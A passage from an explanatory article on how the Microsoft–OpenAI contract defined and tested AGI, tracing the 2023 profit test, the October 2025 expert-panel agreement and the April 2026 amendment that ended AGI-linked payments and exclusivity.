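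A sum of money looks like the same kind of solution. Judges have no established method for deciding whether a machine outperforms people at most valuable work, but they often hear accountants disagree about a company's expected profits. Reuters quotes Altman as saying "we built AGI" in a late 2025 podcast, which shows how loosely people can use the term without an agreed measure.

But this defence works much better for profits already earned than for expected profits, which the companies reportedly chose as the test. Auditors can check last year's profits, but expected profits depend on assumptions about customers, prices and competitors, so the two sides would still have had a lot to dispute. The test was more precise than the charter's definition, but much less precise than the $100 billion figure made it seem.

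The profit test makes more sense as protection for investors. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars for a limited return and the use of OpenAI's technology. Under the 2023 terms, it would not lose the technology until OpenAI could pay that return in full. A lender might similarly keep a claim on a borrower's property until the borrower can repay the loan. This explains why the threshold was the amount owed to early investors rather than a measure of what a machine can do.

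An economic test of AGI could measure something broader than one company's profits. According to Reuters, Nadella dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and suggested growth of 10% a year in the world economy as the real measure of success. Such growth would be even harder than profit to connect to a particular system, but it would count benefits to customers and the public, which is closer to the aim of OpenAI's charter.

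OpenAI had excluded AGI from the 2019 licence partly to keep such powerful technology out of one company's commercial control. The 2023 test protected investors but worked against that aim, because Microsoft could have kept control for as long as the technology was not expected to be profitable enough. Heise pointed out that Microsoft might one day put the equivalent of AGI into its products while the companies were not yet allowed, for financial reasons, to call it that.

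## How the AGI test was renegotiated and then removed

In December 2024, the month the profit test became public, OpenAI announced that it would unwind its capped-profit structure. OpenAI called the plan Project Watershed internally, according to GeekWire. It needed Microsoft's consent for the restructuring, and Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed from their contract. The two companies spent most of 2025 negotiating over both issues.

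### What each side could threaten

OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI. Microsoft could have fought a declaration in court, but in the meantime its access to the models would have been in doubt while it was selling products built on them. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) described reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration based on one high-performing model. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* mentioned rumours that OpenAI was considering legal action over anticompetitive conduct.

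Microsoft could refuse to consent to OpenAI's planned conversion. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the approval rights the company had held since 2019 covered it. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was blocking the plan because it wanted the AGI clause removed. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was prepared to leave the talks if the two sides couldn't agree on issues such as the size of its future stake. Microsoft would then rely on its existing contract for access until 2030, according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft prepared to walk away from high-stakes OpenAI talks*.

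Microsoft was also under less time pressure than OpenAI. A funding round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025, and it stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it missed the deadline, The Verge reported in *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. A court fight over whether OpenAI had reached AGI could easily have lasted past then.

OpenAI's research could have made a declaration of AGI harder to defend. WIRED reported in 2025 on an unreleased OpenAI paper that sorted AI systems into five levels of capability. A draft from September 2024 placed many of the company's models at the lowest level. If OpenAI had published the scale and then declared AGI, Microsoft could have asked which level counted as AGI and whether the new system had reached it. Without a published scale, OpenAI's board could rely on the charter's much vaguer definition.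 OpenAI denied holding the paper back because of Microsoft.

In 2025, a scale would mostly have given Microsoft evidence that AGI was still some way off, though it might eventually have helped OpenAI if one of the company's systems had clearly reached the top level.

### Turning a capped claim into shares

The companies also had to decide how much of the new OpenAI Microsoft would own. Microsoft's old claim was for up to $92 billion plus annual increases, which would be a larger share of OpenAI if the company were valued lower. This may help explain why the two sides' banks valued OpenAI so differently. GeekWire found that Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued it at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A claim of $92 billion would be 26% of Goldman's figure but more than half of Morgan Stanley's highest.

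On September 11, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The memorandum set Microsoft's stake at 32.5%. By the time the deal closed on October 28, new investment had diluted the stake to about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion at OpenAI's $500 billion valuation.

Microsoft's stake was therefore worth more than its capped claim, even if the first 20% increase had already raised that claim to about $110 billion. The value of the new shares was also uncapped. By October 2025 the trade was probably good for Microsoft, even though it gave up a claim that OpenAI would have had to pay before the nonprofit received the remaining profits.

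### The October 2025 agreement

The new agreement kept AGI in the contract but reduced what Microsoft could lose. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Edwards (2025) noted in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* that the panel's decision would significantly change how the companies shared technology and revenue.

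The companies did not name the panel's members or explain how it would decide. They also did not define AGI, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out, and Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition. The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI's board, but outsiders could not judge how independent or demanding the panel would be.

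Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Only the exclusivity of those rights still depended on AGI. If the panel had verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft could have kept using OpenAI's models for another four years, but OpenAI could also have licensed them to Microsoft's competitors.

Microsoft's rights to research would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Research meant the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems, and included models intended only for internal use. It did not otherwise include the design of the models or their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Microsoft would therefore keep what it needed to run OpenAI's products but could lose access to the methods OpenAI was using to build their successors.

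OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, although it could spread the payments over a longer period. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI as early as it could. At the 20% rate given in Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*, ending the payments would save it $20 billion a year once annual revenue reached $100 billion.

Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to stay within limits on computing power. The companies set these limits well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

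In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, told Nolan that Microsoft had traded cloud exclusivity, "something it was struggling to meet anyway", for long-term access to the technology. OpenAI got its restructuring and the funding that depended on it.

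### Did the profit test survive?

The restructuring removed the basis for the $100 billion total, which was the sum of investors' maximum returns. Investors now held ordinary shares, with no limit on their returns.

The companies could have written the old total into the new contract as a fixed number, but neither has said publicly whether they did, and press coverage doesn't settle it. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026). They were describing what had changed since the October 2025 agreement, so the statement rules out a change between October and February but doesn't show whether the October agreement had already dropped the profit test.

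The test probably lapsed in October. Its main purpose was to let Microsoft keep the technology until OpenAI could pay the promised return, and after the restructuring no such return was promised. Microsoft's access through 2032 also no longer depended on AGI. The "contractual definition" in the February statement could have been the charter's wording alone.

### The April 2026 amendment

The February statement responded to questions about OpenAI's new partners. OpenAI had just announced a deal with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion and would become the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Under the October agreement, Azure had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API until AGI. Foley (2026) recalled in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took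 no legal action.

Two months later, the companies changed the contract again. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue Microsoft earns from OpenAI's models.

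OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not contain the term AGI, but Willison, The Verge and Foley all took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone. They are surely right about the payments and the licence. The companies did not mention the separate research rights, which under the October terms could end when the panel verified AGI.

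| Date of terms | Test for AGI | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition | OpenAI's board | OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to new technology |
| 2023 | The charter's definition, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in total profits for early investors | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's agreement needed on the profits | OpenAI could stop giving Microsoft access to its models |
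| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | Revenue share, exclusivity and research rights would end, but the licence to models and products would run through 2032 |
| April 2026 | None for the licence or revenue share | Nobody | The licence runs through 2032, and the revenue share through 2030 or until it reaches the cap |

The companies did not publish the size of the cap. In May 2026 The Information put it at $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the figure.

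### Why a fixed sum is easier to forecast

Under the October agreement, anyone estimating OpenAI's future costs had to guess when a panel with unknown members would verify AGI under an unpublished definition. The guess made a very large difference:

Total payments = 20% × OpenAI's revenue up to the date of verification

Under OpenAI's autumn 2025 revenue projections, the company would have owed Microsoft $18 billion for 2026 and 2027 if the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027. If the panel had verified it at the end of 2030, OpenAI would have owed $107 billion for 2026 through 2030. Without verification, the payments would have continued, because the October agreement set no end date.

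Under the reported cap, OpenAI owes at most $38 billion, which is 20% of $190 billion in revenue. It is unclear from what date payments count towards the cap. If they count from January 2026, OpenAI would reach the cap at the end of 2028 under the autumn 2025 projections. OpenAI has since told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. At that pace, it would reach the cap by the middle of 2028 if revenue did not fall after 2027.

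OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments by reaching AGI in exchange for a cap on what it could owe if AGI came late or never. On the autumn 2025 projections, it would have paid less under the October terms than under the cap only if the panel had verified AGI before the end of 2028. Even someone optimistic about the technology might have preferred the cap, since the October terms also required a panel to agree that AGI had been reached.

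The timing of the payments also affects profit. A $20 billion payment on $100 billion of revenue would exceed the $14 billion profit that OpenAI originally forecast for 2029. Investors in a public offering would want to know whether OpenAI will still owe that much, and The Information's report suggested that the cap could strengthen OpenAI's pitch to them. In June 2026 OpenAI said it had filed confidentially to go public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

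### Who gained

Microsoft gave up exclusivity and a revenue share that could have exceeded $100 billion. It no longer has to pay OpenAI for sales of OpenAI's models, and a declaration of AGI can't stop the payments it receives. Foley noted that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. Microsoft therefore also has a strong interest in OpenAI's finances, and a smaller revenue share leaves OpenAI with more money to pay for those orders.

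Wes Miller, an analyst at Foley's firm, Directions on Microsoft, thought the looser terms might ease regulators' concerns about Microsoft locking in customers. David Berry, also an analyst there, expected both companies to benefit as customers spread their spending across several AI suppliers, but thought OpenAI had the harder task. Microsoft can choose the best models from any developer, while OpenAI has to keep producing models that cloud providers want to sell.

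The amendment was clearly better for investors in either company, because they no longer have to predict how a panel will interpret AGI. But Steven Levy argued in WIRED in 2025, while the companies were still negotiating, that deleting the clause would mean losing a public benchmark for AGI. Under the clause, two well-informed companies with billions of dollars at stake would have had to argue, perhaps in open court, over whether a particular system qualified.

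The clause was never much of a public benchmark, though. The 2019 contract stayed secret until a month after the amendment, the 2023 wording appears never to have been published, and the companies did not name the panel. Each side also had a financial reason to argue for the answer that suited it. Now that the payments are no longer tied to AGI, OpenAI could publish a scale like the one in its five-levels paper without weakening its position against Microsoft. The public has lost the chance of a revealing dispute, but that loss is smaller than Levy's argument implies.

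The clause's original protection against concentrated power is harder to replace. In 2019 OpenAI excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence because OpenAI's charter warned of that risk. Microsoft's licence now covers AGI through 2032, and Microsoft also holds shares in OpenAI with no cap on returns. The main protection left in the licence is that it is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can offer the same technology to others.
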